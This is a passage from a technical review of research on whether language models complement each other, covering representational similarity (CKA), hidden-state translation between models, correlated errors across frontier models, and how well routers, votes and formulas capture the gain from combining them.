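Usama and Chang attribute the difficulty result to attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier token. In six models, attention was more evenly spread on questions that fewer models solved. Longer prompts also give attention more tokens to spread over, and the analysis doesn't control for length.

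In 83 of the 91 pairs, CKA was higher on questions the two models answered differently than on questions they answered the same way. It was 0.959 when both were wrong, 0.935 when only one was right and 0.897 when both were right. Similarity was thus high on the questions where one model could have helped the other. But the number of questions in each category differs from pair to pair, and so does the inflation of CKA. The result also compares different questions for the same two models, whereas someone choosing a partner for model A needs to know whether models with a lower CKA to A also differ more from A in their errors.

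**Later layers.** Usama and Chang divide each model at the first layer where a simple classifier can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. CKA was more than 0.40 lower after this point than before it in 89 of the 91 pairs. But they also report a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers" in another comparison, and Murphy and Brostow found 0.76 in late layers. The studies differ in inputs, kinds of model and definitions of "late", so their results don't strictly contradict each other. At the last token of a question, the final layers are also preparing the first word of the reply. Models that begin their replies differently could therefore have a low CKA in these layers even if they reached the answer in the same way.

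The layer that first turns tokens into vectors had a CKA of 0.000. Usama and Chang attribute this to differences in vocabulary, but standard CKA should be well above zero even for unrelated activations. More likely, all the prompts ended in the same token, so its initial vector would be the same for every question and there would be no variation to compare.

The higher score for untrained models suggests that much of the measured similarity comes from architecture, but inflated CKA scores could also produce this result. With 800 questions and 3,072 dimensions, two sets of independent noise would have a CKA of 0.79. The activations of trained language models often have very large variance along a few directions, which reduces the inflation. If the activations of untrained models are more evenly spread, their scores will be inflated more.

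Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found an even larger reversal. CKA between the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5 was about 0.01 after training and 0.81 before. Neighbour overlap was higher for trained models, at 0.18 to 0.30 against 0.05 to 0.06 for untrained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversal to the large directions and prefers the neighbour measure. But in Usama and Chang's study, neighbour overlap was higher for untrained models, at 0.592 against 0.435. Untrained networks may give similar vectors to prompts that share many words, so two of them could agree on neighbours without having learned anything. It is therefore still unclear how much similarity training adds for benchmark questions.

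Usama and Chang also tested whether models share information about correctness. They trained a classifier on one model's states to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always predicting the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the classifier relied on changed only 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in a broader one. They conclude that the models share this information but hardly use it. However, a three-point advantage is weak evidence that the models share much of this information, and the same information may have remained in other directions after the removal.

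### Representation and function can come apart

The idea that CKA and behaviour can differ also has theoretical support. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved that representational and functional similarity can be entirely separate in deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix.

Stretching a network's hidden state can lower its CKA with the original almost to zero, but the outputs stay the same if later layers undo the stretch. Two networks can also have identical hidden states, and so a CKA of 1, yet give completely different outputs because their later layers differ.

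The hidden states of real language models have less freedom to differ by stretching, because most models rescale the hidden state to a standard length before each block of layers uses it. Murphy and Brostow prove that with this kind of normalisation, the weights that follow can undo only a rotation or a uniform change of scale. Stretching the hidden state along only some directions would therefore usually change the model's behaviour. The proof doesn't rule out that models with identical hidden states use them differently in later layers.

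### Moving hidden states between models

Putting one model's hidden state into another model tests how similar their representations are more directly than computing a similarity score. If the second model can use the state, the two representations must be compatible in some way that affects behaviour.

Murphy and Brostow found that a rotation is often enough to carry directions from one model to another. They fitted the rotation on the J-space directions of 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Adding a rotated direction to the receiving model's late layers made the intended word its top prediction more than 96% of the time. The rotated directions' effects on other words had a correlation of 0.72 with those of the receiving model's own directions, compared with 0.78 for the best linear map. A rotation fitted on words also carried personality-trait directions between instruction-tuned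 models, where they had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions.

A linear map can also translate one model's final state into a form that another model's output matrix can decode. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, fitted such maps on 4,000 examples and tested them on 100 MMLU questions. Alone, Qwen2.5-7B got 70 right and Llama3-8B got 58. The combination got 68 when Llama's output matrix decoded Qwen's translated states, and 48 when Qwen's output matrix decoded Llama's.

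Gorbett and Jana's pairs of models were less successful at writing free text. The best pairs wrote coherent replies, but language models acting as judges scored these only 60% to 70% as high as a single model's. Quality depended heavily on whether the two models split text into the same tokens (correlation 0.90 across 23 pairs). Pairs that included a very small model usually produced poor text.

Gorbett and Jana find that their maps work only in the last one or two layers, and infer that the models share an output format rather than a way of reasoning. Their test doesn't establish this because, by their description, it sends the translated state straight to the receiver's output matrix, which probably couldn't decode a middle-layer state even if it came from the receiver itself.

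*NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by running the receiver's remaining layers. The researchers joined Pythia, a transformer, to RWKV, a recurrent model that carries a fixed-size memory forward instead of storing information about every earlier token. They left both models unchanged and trained an adapter to translate states from either model into a common space and back. The first five layers of Pythia followed by the last 27 layers of RWKV answered multiple-choice questions about as accurately as RWKV alone.

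That result shows that translation can work in early layers and across very different architectures, but the conditions were favourable because both models have 32 layers of the same width, the same tokenizer and the same pretraining data. None of the combinations matched Pythia in multiple-choice accuracy, and they predicted text much worse on Wikipedia articles, which were unlike the adapter's training data.

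Even a good translation of one model's internal states into another's may have little effect on what the receiving model writes. Cárdenas Piepereit trained small networks to translate middle-layer states among Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. Among 20 questions, a translated state was closest to the correct one 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. He then inserted translated states while the receiving model was generating text, and checked whether the text was closest to the source question. It was in 23.3% of trials from Qwen2 to Phi-3, but in none of the trials with Mistral as the receiving model.

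The positive result is 7 successes in 30 trials, which used only ten questions with three attempts each. The usual significance test treats all 30 trials as independent, so it overstates the evidence. The generated text was also only loosely related to the source. For example, a state from a question about the square of 9 led to a calculation of a triangle's area.

### Translation does not imply redundancy

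Qwen can have something to offer Llama even though Llama's output matrix can decode Qwen's states. In Gorbett and Jana's results, a linear map translated those states well enough to preserve nearly all of Qwen's accuracy. Yet Qwen answered 12 more questions correctly than Llama, so it got at least 12 right that Llama didn't.

Even if two models share a common format, B is redundant for A only if A's states can reconstruct B's closely enough to recover B's right answers on the questions where B could help. The map from Llama to Qwen comes close to testing this. If Llama's final states had contained everything Qwen needed in a form a linear map could extract, the combination might have approached Qwen's score of 70. It scored 48, which suggests that something was missing. But 48 is also lower than Llama's own score of 58, so the map itself must have lost information.

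A map from one model's representations to another's can also have a low average error while missing a small pattern that separates right from wrong answers, if it reproduces the large patterns that distinguish one subject from another. Small patterns have little effect on the average error for the same reason that they have little effect on CKA.

Successful translation is useful for linking two models, because it means a small adapter can carry information from one to the other. Translation can fail merely because the models split text into different tokens, so failure isn't evidence that they complement each other. A stitched model's accuracy is also weak evidence of what a link between two complete models could achieve, because such a link has more information to use. In *NinaXander*, the later layers receive only what the first model's early layers and the adapter pass on, so neither model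 is run in full.

### Shared data and tasks

Shared training data is an obvious reason for similarity. Usama and Chang cite experiments by Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) as evidence that overlap in both datasets and tasks makes representations more similar. Language models overlap heavily in both, because they learn to predict the next token on text that often comes from the same public sources.

Simple word statistics explain only a small part of the similarity that Murphy and Brostow measured. When they removed whatever could be predicted from how often words occur together and from GloVe, an older set of word vectors based on such counts, J-space CKA fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. Training data could still be the main cause, since shared training text also contains facts, arguments and styles that counts of neighbouring words don't capture.

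Architecture may also affect similarity. In Cárdenas Piepereit's small study, middle-layer CKA was between 0.16 and 0.42 for pairs of models that process text from left to right, but at most 0.11 for pairs that included FLAN-T5, whose encoder also uses later words. This evidence is inconclusive because neighbour overlap didn't clearly separate the two groups.

### Newer and closed models

None of these studies measures CKA on an open-weight model released in 2026 or on the hidden states of closed frontier chat models. The most recent language models in Murphy and Brostow's comparison, Qwen3 and Gemma-3, date from 2025, and Usama and Chang's models are older.

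The nearest evidence on closed models comes from Gorbett and Jana. They compared embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. Their comparison included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Cohere and two open models, and CKA ranged from 0.595 to 0.881. These are standard CKA scores on 2,000 texts, so they may be somewhat inflated. Developers also train embedding models specifically to place texts with similar meanings close together, so agreement between them is less surprising than agreement between chat models.

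CKA scores level off above one billion parameters, which gives some reason to expect larger models to score about the same as Murphy and Brostow's models on the same words. But their largest model has 32 billion parameters, and base models lack the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning used to train chat models. This training could make the representations of two frontier models more or less alike.

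## How often current frontier models fail on the same questions

The evidence on shared errors covers many closed models, unlike the evidence on representations. Nearly all of it shows that language models miss the same questions more often than they would if their errors were independent. How much a second model could still add varies widely with the task and the pool of models.

### Findings from 2025

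Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives the rate expected by chance there as one third.

Models that shared an architecture or provider made more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models also made highly correlated errors, even when they had different architectures and came from different companies. Choosing two strong models from different developers therefore doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes.

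Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They used CAPA, which adjusts for the two models' accuracies.

Part of this trend may come from the questions, because mistakes in the answer key and unusually tempting wrong options account for a larger share of the errors that more accurate models have in common.

Goel and colleagues also tested how the similarity between two models affects one's judgment of the other's answers. Nine models judged 39 models' free-text answers to MMLU-Pro questions without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

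Across all the models, the correlation between a judge's acceptance rate and its similarity to the model it was judging averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because more accurate models should get higher scores and also tend to be more similar to capable judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The most likely explanation is that judges accept mistakes they would have made themselves.

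In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' answers. Across 12 pairs, the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had been less similar. It apparently gained something useful from the weaker model, although through training rather than a combiner.

### Fifteen models and 67 models

In June 2026, Chen measured joint failures in two pools of more recent models. The smaller pool has 15 models from nine providers, ranging from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to cheap models such as GPT-5-nano. They answered a mix of questions from four older benchmarks, on which strong models now get most answers right, and a harder set from MMLU-Pro. The larger pool has 67 models from 21 providers and adds models such as GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3. Some of the tests on the larger pool cover only some of its models.

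| Questions | Models | Number of questions | Best member's accuracy | Questions all models missed | Oracle gain | Mean error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of four older benchmarks | 15 | 480 | 0.923 | 16 (0.033) | 0.044 | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15 | 200 | 0.850 | 6 (0.030) | 0.120 | 0.38 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 67 | 330 | 0.836 | 17 (0.052) | 0.112 | 0.53 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 0.825 | 5 (0.079) | 0.096 | 0.27 |
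| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0.846 | 0 | 0.154 | 0.25 |

The 15 models failed together about equally often on the older benchmarks and on MMLU-Pro, but the oracle gain was nearly three times as large on MMLU-Pro. The best model missed 15% of the questions on MMLU-Pro and 7.7% of those on the older benchmarks, so there were more errors for the other models to correct on MMLU-Pro.

The oracle gains in the table are for whole pools. Pairing a pool's best model with one other member can't produce a larger gain, and will usually produce a much smaller one.

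Using models from different providers lowered the error correlation only slightly. On the mix of older benchmarks, the average was 0.53 for two models from the same provider and 0.46 for two from different providers. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

The GPQA result depends heavily on the multiple-choice format. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, all of them would miss a question only about three times in ten million. A large pool will almost never fail together on such a test, even on questions that no model can answer without guessing. The perfect oracle accuracy includes lucky guesses that no combiner could identify, so the oracle gain of 0.154 overstates what a combiner could achieve.

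When Chen removed the answer options from 79 multiple-choice questions, all the models failed on the same 10, a joint failure rate of 0.127. With the options, at least one model had answered each question correctly. The 95% confidence interval for the joint failure rate is wide, from 0.062 to 0.220, but it excludes zero.

Removing the answer options raised the best model's error rate from 9% to 23%, along with the joint failure rate. If these error rates apply to the same 79 questions, the oracle gain was 0.09 with options and about 0.10 without them. The highest accuracy that a selection combiner could reach fell, but its margin over the best model hardly changed, so the higher joint failure rate does not mean that combining models became less useful.

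### From pairs to larger pools

Accuracies and pairwise correlations determine the joint failure rate for two models but not for three or more. For example, three models might each get 200 of the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong. In both pools below, each pair of models shares exactly 100 errors, so every pairwise correlation is 0.375.

| | Pool P | Pool Q |
|---|---|---|
| All three models wrong | 0 | 100 |
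| Exactly two wrong | 300 | 0 |
| Exactly one wrong | 0 | 300 |
| None wrong | 700 | 600 |
| Oracle accuracy | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 0.70 | 0.90 |

In pool P, at least one model is right on every question, but whenever one model fails, another fails with it and the two outvote the third. Voting therefore lowers accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70. In pool Q, when models fail, either one fails or all three do, so voting raises accuracy to 0.90. Pairwise correlations alone don't distinguish the two pools.

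A researcher could estimate how often all models fail together by assuming how their errors depend on each other. One common choice is the Gaussian copula of hidden scores that Turkmen and colleagues used. Chen fitted this copula to MATH-500, where the hidden scores had an average correlation of 0.78. It predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of questions, but they did so on 5.2%. Giving each pair of models its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%.

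The prediction was accurate for pairs but became less accurate as Chen drew larger random groups from the pool. For all 67 models, the observed rate was 2.5 times the predicted rate, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.7 to 3.4. In competitive programming, the ratio was 3.1, with an interval from 1.5 to 6.2. Estimates of a large ensemble's potential performance based on a Gaussian copula may therefore be too optimistic.

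Chen's explanation is that a few questions defeat every model. Suppose a share π of questions does so, and on the rest each model errs independently at rate α. The joint failure rate for m models is then

π + (1 − π)αᵐ.

With π = 0.05 and α = 0.20, the rate is 0.088 for two models and almost exactly 0.05 for ten. Adding more models can't bring it below 0.05, whereas a Gaussian copula fitted to the same pairwise correlation predicts a rate that keeps falling towards zero.

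Every model may miss the same question because the question is hard, but also because the answer key is wrong or the grading program rejects a valid form of the answer. There is some reason to suspect the grading on MATH-500, because the best of 67 models scored only 0.836 on it even though it is one of the four benchmarks in the mix that Chen calls saturated. Reading the answers to the 17 questions that every model missed could settle this. Like wrong answer keys, such grading faults would make the joint failure rate too high but would hardly affect the oracle gain.

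Each of these joint failure rates is based on only 5 to 17 questions that every model failed. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.030 to 0.081 on MATH-500 and from 0.026 to 0.176 in competitive programming. Chen's test of whether a combiner is worth building uses the lower end of such an interval. If all the models fail on the same 3.0% or more of MATH-500 questions, no selection combiner can exceed an accuracy of 0.970, so none can beat the best member by more than 0.134.

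### What routers and votes achieved

On the mix of older benchmarks, the oracle gain of 0.044 came from about 21 questions that Claude Opus 4.8 got wrong and at least one other model got right. Chen tried four routers on this set, and none captured more than a small part of that gain.

The simplest router used word frequencies and the subject of the question to predict which model would be right. On questions held back from training, it scored 0.906, compared with 0.901 for the best single model. That is 9% of the oracle gain, and the confidence interval includes a substantial loss. A more elaborate predictor of each model's success did slightly worse than the best single model. Another router, trained to pick the best model for each question directly, fell below the best single model by more than the whole oracle gain. Chen also gave GPT-5-mini a summary of every model's strengths and asked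 it to choose a model for each question, and it always chose the best single model.

Chen concludes that a prompt contains little information about which model will be right when strong models disagree. That may be true, but the experiment tests it weakly, because 21 questions give a trained router very few useful examples. The GPT-5-mini router needed no training, but it had only a general description of each model, so always choosing the strongest was a reasonable policy. None of the four routers could see the models' answers or their confidence in them. Chen does report a similar result on MMLU-Pro, where routing could have helped more but the router still did worse than the best single model.

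Majority votes did worse than the routers that only matched the best model. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from the 15-model pool. On average, the vote was less accurate than the group's best member by 0.02 on the older benchmarks and by 0.10 on MMLU-Pro, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. On MMLU-Pro, groups with lower error correlation appeared to do somewhat better at a given level of accuracy, but the confidence interval for this effect included zero.

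Mixing models helped when their accuracies were close. Chen selected six models that scored between 0.74 and 0.865 on MMLU-Pro, then compared ensembles of three different models with ensembles of three samples from the best one. The average error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated samples of one model. The mixed ensembles' accuracy was 0.027 higher on average.

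This is the most direct evidence in Chen's study that a different model can add more than another attempt by the same one. The advantage ranged from 0.010 to 0.050 across all 60 random divisions of the sampled answers. These divisions reuse the same models and questions, so they don't show that the result would hold for other models. On MATH-500, where the different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, the advantage was 0.020 and not statistically significant.

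In Chen's cascade, GPT-5-nano answered each question five times, and the system passed the question to Claude Opus 4.8 if the answers were inconsistent. On held-out questions, the cascade's accuracy was 0.114 higher than that of a system with the same budget that passed on questions at random. This is evidence that a cascade can save money, but not that GPT-5-nano corrected any of Opus's errors.

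### Shared errors in law, medicine, programming and fact-checking

Studies of particular fields give some idea of what these shared errors are. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions written by law students and lawyers and reviewed by experts. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on decisions about cancer treatment. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Pato Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) ran programs by 12 mostly older or smaller models on the same test inputs. Pavlíček and colleagues studied fact-checking systems in which one model audits evidence that another proposed.

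| Study | Pool | Task | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manrique and colleagues | 15 models | 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law | Questions every model missed | 1.6% |
| Manrique and colleagues | 15 models | The same 305 questions | How often models that failed chose the same wrong option | 87% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 models | 2,005 oncology decisions | Decisions no model got fully right | 42.1% |
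| Pato Nogueira and colleagues | 12 models | 224 programming problems | Pairs of programs that shared failures significantly more than chance | 65.9% |
| Pavlíček and colleagues | 4 open-weight models from three families | 300 factual claims | Accuracy of audited verdicts, across different auditors | 77% to 81% |

Each row uses a different statistic, so the values can't rank the fields or the pools.

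Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model on the legal questions, with an accuracy of 90.5%. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the oracle gain was 7.9 percentage points. A majority vote scored 84.3%, which was better than the average model (74.6%) but worse than Gemini. If the models had the same accuracies but made independent errors, the vote would have scored about 98%.

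Manrique and colleagues conclude that no unsupervised way of combining the answers recovers the models' collective knowledge. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it tested only one method, a vote that counted every model equally. A vote among just the four models that scored above 0.85 might have done better.

Every model got the same five questions wrong, but not all of these failures reveal a gap in legal knowledge. One question required a document that the prompt did not include, and Manrique and colleagues classify another as ambiguous and a third as contested doctrine. On the remaining two, the right option was "both" or "none", but the models tended to choose a more specific answer. This looks like a shared bias, which using a different model from the same pool would not correct.

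Manrique and colleagues also grouped models by how often they chose the same option. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they infer that ability matters more than developer. But two models as accurate as Opus and Gemini would both be right on 79% of questions even if their results were independent, so a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone would be a better test.

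**Oncology.** The 42.1% figure depends on strict grading, which counts a partly correct answer as a failure. All nine models received partial credit on more than half of these 845 decisions. Among the 1,586 decisions based on treatment guidelines, all nine models were completely wrong on only nine. Most of the partial answers were poor, though, with an average content score of 0.09 out of 1.

The answer key is also more reliable for some decisions than for others. For 419 colorectal cancer cases, the key is the treatment that doctors gave in a published case report. Such reports favour unusual cases, and a model could recommend a reasonable treatment that differs from the one given. In 66.4% of these cases, no model was fully right, compared with 35.7% of the guideline decisions. Two oncologists audited 80 of the decisions that no model got right and agreed that the key was wrong in only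 two, but just three of the 80 were colorectal cases.

Zhang and colleagues also report the oracle gain for an actual pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Minimax M2.7. Sonnet was fully right on 34.2% of the decisions, and at least one of the two was right on 45.3%. No other partner would have increased coverage more, even though GLM-5.1 was more accurate than Minimax on both types of decision. Adding GPT-5.5 as a third model raised coverage to 50.7%, and the other six models together brought it to 57.9%. A pair can therefore have a large oracle gain even when every model in the pool fails on many of the same decisions. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a combiner could achieve this gain.

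**Programming.** The programming study discarded programs that failed basic tests and measured whether the remaining ones failed on the same inputs. For two programs run on T tests, its similarity score Z is related to the ordinary correlation r between their failures by

Z = r√(T − 1).

The average score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Pato Nogueira and colleagues take this as a sign that failures become more similar under difficult conditions. But the score rises with the number of tests, and each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases. The corresponding correlations are roughly 0.68 and 0.77, so most of the increase comes from having more tests.

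The study also found that stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones, the opposite of the trend in the 2025 studies. It compared failures on different inputs to one program, while the 2025 studies compared failures on different questions, so its result doesn't refute that trend. But it suggests that the relation between ability and similarity may depend on the task.

Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44%, raising reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved only 27% and 24% of the possible improvement, so using different models helped. These gains are relative to the average program, and a vote that beats the average can still be less reliable than the best program in the group.

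Pavlíček and colleagues gave every fact-checking system they tested the same evidence for each claim. In their most elaborate system, two roles propose quotations for and against the claim, an auditor decides what each quotation establishes, and a program derives the verdict. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make the verdicts more accurate, nor did it make them more independent of the verdicts of a single model that judged the claim directly.

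Asking the same model repeatedly worked about as well as adding the extra roles. A model with 9 billion parameters judged 186 of the 300 claims correctly by itself. Asking it five times with the evidence in different orders and taking the majority verdict raised this to 196. Using the audited system's verdict whenever that system reached one, and the model's own verdict otherwise, gave 195.

### Claude and Gemini as a contrary case

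Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, had 47 people compare ten systems' answers to 62 open-ended questions with each question's expert reference answer. The study converted their ratings into deviations from the reference, from 0% to 100%. Across the questions, the deviations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were nearly uncorrelated (0.12), while the average correlation among the other eight systems was 0.90.

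Claude and Gemini also had the lowest deviations, at 47.0% and 49.4%, so random failures by a weak model do not explain why they seem different. Gemini did better on reasoning, with a deviation of 26.3% against Claude's 40.1%, while Claude did much better on professional knowledge, at 45.9% against 82.7%. Choosing the better of the two for each of the six subject areas in hindsight would have lowered the average deviation to about 42%. Predicting a question's subject is far easier than predicting which model will answer it correctly, so a router that picks a model by subject might achieve some of this improvement, though Aledhari and colleagues did not test one.

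This evidence is weaker than it first appears because an answer can deviate greatly from the reference and still be correct. The other eight systems had deviations between 77.6% and 80.5%, while ratings chosen at random would average 50%. Eight leading systems are unlikely to have answered that badly. Aledhari and colleagues argue that the ratings do not merely reflect style, partly because the gap between the two groups varied so much between questions, but they acknowledge that using a single reference answer may penalise valid alternatives.

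The correlation of 0.90 among the other systems is also hard to interpret. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both used GPT-5.2 in this study, yet every pair among the eight had a correlation between 0.85 and 0.95, including pairs from different developers. Either those developers' models were almost as alike as two products built on one model, or the ratings could not distinguish them. For Claude and Gemini, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation, based on 62 questions, is about −0.13 to 0.36. This result is a good reason to test that pair on questions with right and wrong answers, where one could count the questions that Claude gets wrong and Gemini gets right.

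### Which pairs researchers have measured

Chen's averages cover every pair among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An average of 0.46 can include pairs with much higher or lower correlations. GPT-5.5 appears only in the larger pool, and the multiple-choice GPQA results omit many of the newest reasoning models because Chen's budget ran out before they had answered every question. Chen stored each model's result on each question, which is enough to calculate the oracle gain for a particular pair.

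Besides Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Minimax M2.7, Zhang and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 received the same verdict as GLM-5 on 80.0% of oncology decisions and as Qwen 3.6-Plus on 80.1%. The two versions of GLM thus agreed no more often than two models from different developers. These raw agreement rates don't show how often one model was right where the other was wrong.

The closed models in these studies all came out by June 2026. A result for one version may not hold for the next, because an update can change both a model's accuracy and the questions it gets wrong. On the oncology guidelines, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 15.8% of decisions fully right, while its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 23.0%. The newer version asked for more evidence far less often, and it committed to a treatment too early more than three times as often. Anyone pairing a newer model with another would have to grade both on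 the same questions again.

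## Whether the two measures predict the gain from combining models

CKA and error correlation help someone choose a pair of models only if they predict the gain from combining them. In 2003, Ludmila Kuncheva and Christopher Whitaker catalogued diversity measures for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, and asked whether the measures predict this gain. According to Kim, who revisited the question for language models, Kuncheva and Whitaker found that diversity was only weakly and inconsistently related to ensemble accuracy on real problems. They also found strong correlations among the measures calculated from a pair's four counts (both right, both wrong, only A right, only B right). Error correlation and error consistency are both calculated from these counts, so switching from one to the other is unlikely to help.

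### Votes of three models

Kim's 30 models form 435 pairs, 4,060 groups of three and 27,405 groups of four. In every group, some member correctly answered a question that the best member got wrong, so the oracle gain was always positive. On a multiple-choice test, lucky guesses are enough to produce such a gain. The majority vote of three models beat the best member in only 9.98% of the groups of three, or about 405 of them.

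Kim ranked the groups of three by realised gain and by each of five measures, then correlated each measure's ranking with the gain ranking. Kim also repeated the correlations after subtracting from both rankings what a linear formula could predict from the members' best and mean accuracy.

| Measure | Correlation with gain | After removing the effect of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict diversity (at least one of two models wrong) | −0.65 | +0.34 |
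| Disagreement (exactly one wrong) | −0.67 | +0.29 |
| Jaccard overlap (both wrong, as a share of questions with any error) | +0.54 | −0.23 |
| Focal diversity (how rarely the others fail where one member fails) | −0.54 | +0.05 |
| Double fault (both wrong) | −0.45 | −0.43 |

In the first column, diversity is associated with worse voting results and overlapping errors with better ones. This is probably because diverse groups tend to contain weak models, which outvote the best member, rather than because diversity itself harms a vote. When accuracy is removed from the comparison, four of the five correlations change sign, all except double fault.

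The negative sign for double fault follows from how voting works. Write d for the average double fault of the three pairs and j for the share of questions that all three models miss. A question that exactly two models miss counts towards one pair's double fault, and a question that all three miss counts towards three. The vote is wrong in both cases, so its error rate is 3d − 2j, and

realised gain = best member's error rate − 3d + 2j.

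For a given d, the vote does better if the shared failures fall on the same few questions. This is why the earlier pools P and Q scored 0.70 and 0.90 despite having the same pairwise overlap. A pairwise measure leaves out j, which helps explain why the link between double fault and gain is only moderate.

The strength of that link also varies. The correlation ranged from about −0.18 to −0.57 across benchmarks, question sets and pools, and was near zero in a pool of models from Chinese developers. It was roughly −0.75 to −0.86 on easy and medium questions, but only −0.18 to −0.22 on hard ones. Kim points out that gains vary little on hard questions, which leaves less for any measure to predict. The weak correlation there matters because people often want a second model for the hard questions.

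Kim's main results are skewed towards easier questions because they cover only the 356 of 500 questions for which a program could parse every model's answer. The models averaged 79% on these and 66% on the rest. When Kim scored each group on every question where the program could parse all its members' answers, 8.05% of the three-model votes won.

Double fault is also a poor way to identify groups that beat their best member. Given one group that did and one that did not, it would rank them correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

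### Why a vote of two cannot win

None of Kim's 435 pairs beat its better model, and none could have, because Kim counts a vote as right only if more than half of the members are right. For a pair, that means both models must be right. In the invented benchmark, models A and B are both right on 700 of the 1,000 questions, so their vote would score 0.70.

Breaking ties at random would raise the pair's accuracy only to 0.78, the average of the two models' accuracies, and always choosing A's answer would only match A's accuracy. Groups of four have the same problem to a lesser degree, because Kim's rule counts every two-against-two split as wrong. No group of four won under that rule, but 4.52% did when Kim accepted the most common answer.

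These zeros result from the voting rule and do not show that pairs of models cannot complement each other. A pair needs a different combiner, such as a router, though Chen's routers captured little of the oracle gain. Other combiners use repeated answers, written reasoning or hidden states.

### Predicting the gain from a weighted vote

Ali claims to have found a law that predicts how much a pair of models gains from pooling repeated answers in a weighted vote. The baseline is the stronger model's most common answer over 24 attempts.

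Ali tested the 45 pairs on SuperGPQA, GPQA Diamond and 98 questions from digital forensics challenges. For the forensics questions, the models used tools to examine disk images and network traffic. The table shows how well each quantity ranked the pairs by realised gain.

| Predictor | SuperGPQA | GPQA Diamond | Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation of right-or-wrong marks | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
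| Accuracy-adjusted correlation | −0.85 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Accuracy gap | −0.77 | −0.42 | −0.80 |
| Oracle gain | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Ali's formula | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.84 |

Plain error correlation, one of the two usual measures, was almost useless for predicting the gain. On the forensic questions it correlated positively with gain, whereas a useful measure of shared errors should correlate negatively. Ali attributes this to accuracy gaps, which can produce a low error correlation when one model is much weaker than the other, as happened with the nested model M.

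Ali's formula combines overlap with accuracy. With the average success and damage rates that Ali measured on SuperGPQA, it reduces to

predicted gain = 0.173 × oracle gain − 0.165 × accuracy gap.

A pair should therefore gain only if its oracle gain is at least about as large as its accuracy gap. The formula predicts a loss of 0.033 for A and the nested model N, compared with the gain of 0.004 for A and B.

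Ali kept these two coefficients fixed for the other datasets, so the results there are a fair test. The formula ranked the model pairs well on the forensic tasks, even though those tasks have little in common with multiple-choice science. On GPQA Diamond it ranked the pairs only moderately well, and its estimates of the size of the gain were slightly worse than predicting zero for every pair. Every dataset used the same ten models, so the test doesn't show that the coefficients would suit other models.

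Most pairs lost accuracy when combined. With 40% of the weight on the weaker model, 20 of the 45 pairs gained on SuperGPQA, 11 on GPQA Diamond and 7 on the forensic questions. The largest gain on SuperGPQA was 2.7 percentage points, for Magistral-Small and MedGemma-27B. Together they scored about 50%, compared with 69.0% for Gemma-4-31B alone. The two most accurate models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, gained 1.5 points.

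Ali's formula is also less useful when the gain is easy to measure directly. The formula needs graded answers from both models, and anyone who has those can often simulate the vote. On SuperGPQA, with two answers per question from each model, simulating the vote ranked the pairs with a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.73 for the formula. The formula is most useful when there is only one answer per question from each model, because the weaker model can then never outvote the stronger one and simulating the vote gives no information about the gain.

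### What Ali and Kim disagree about

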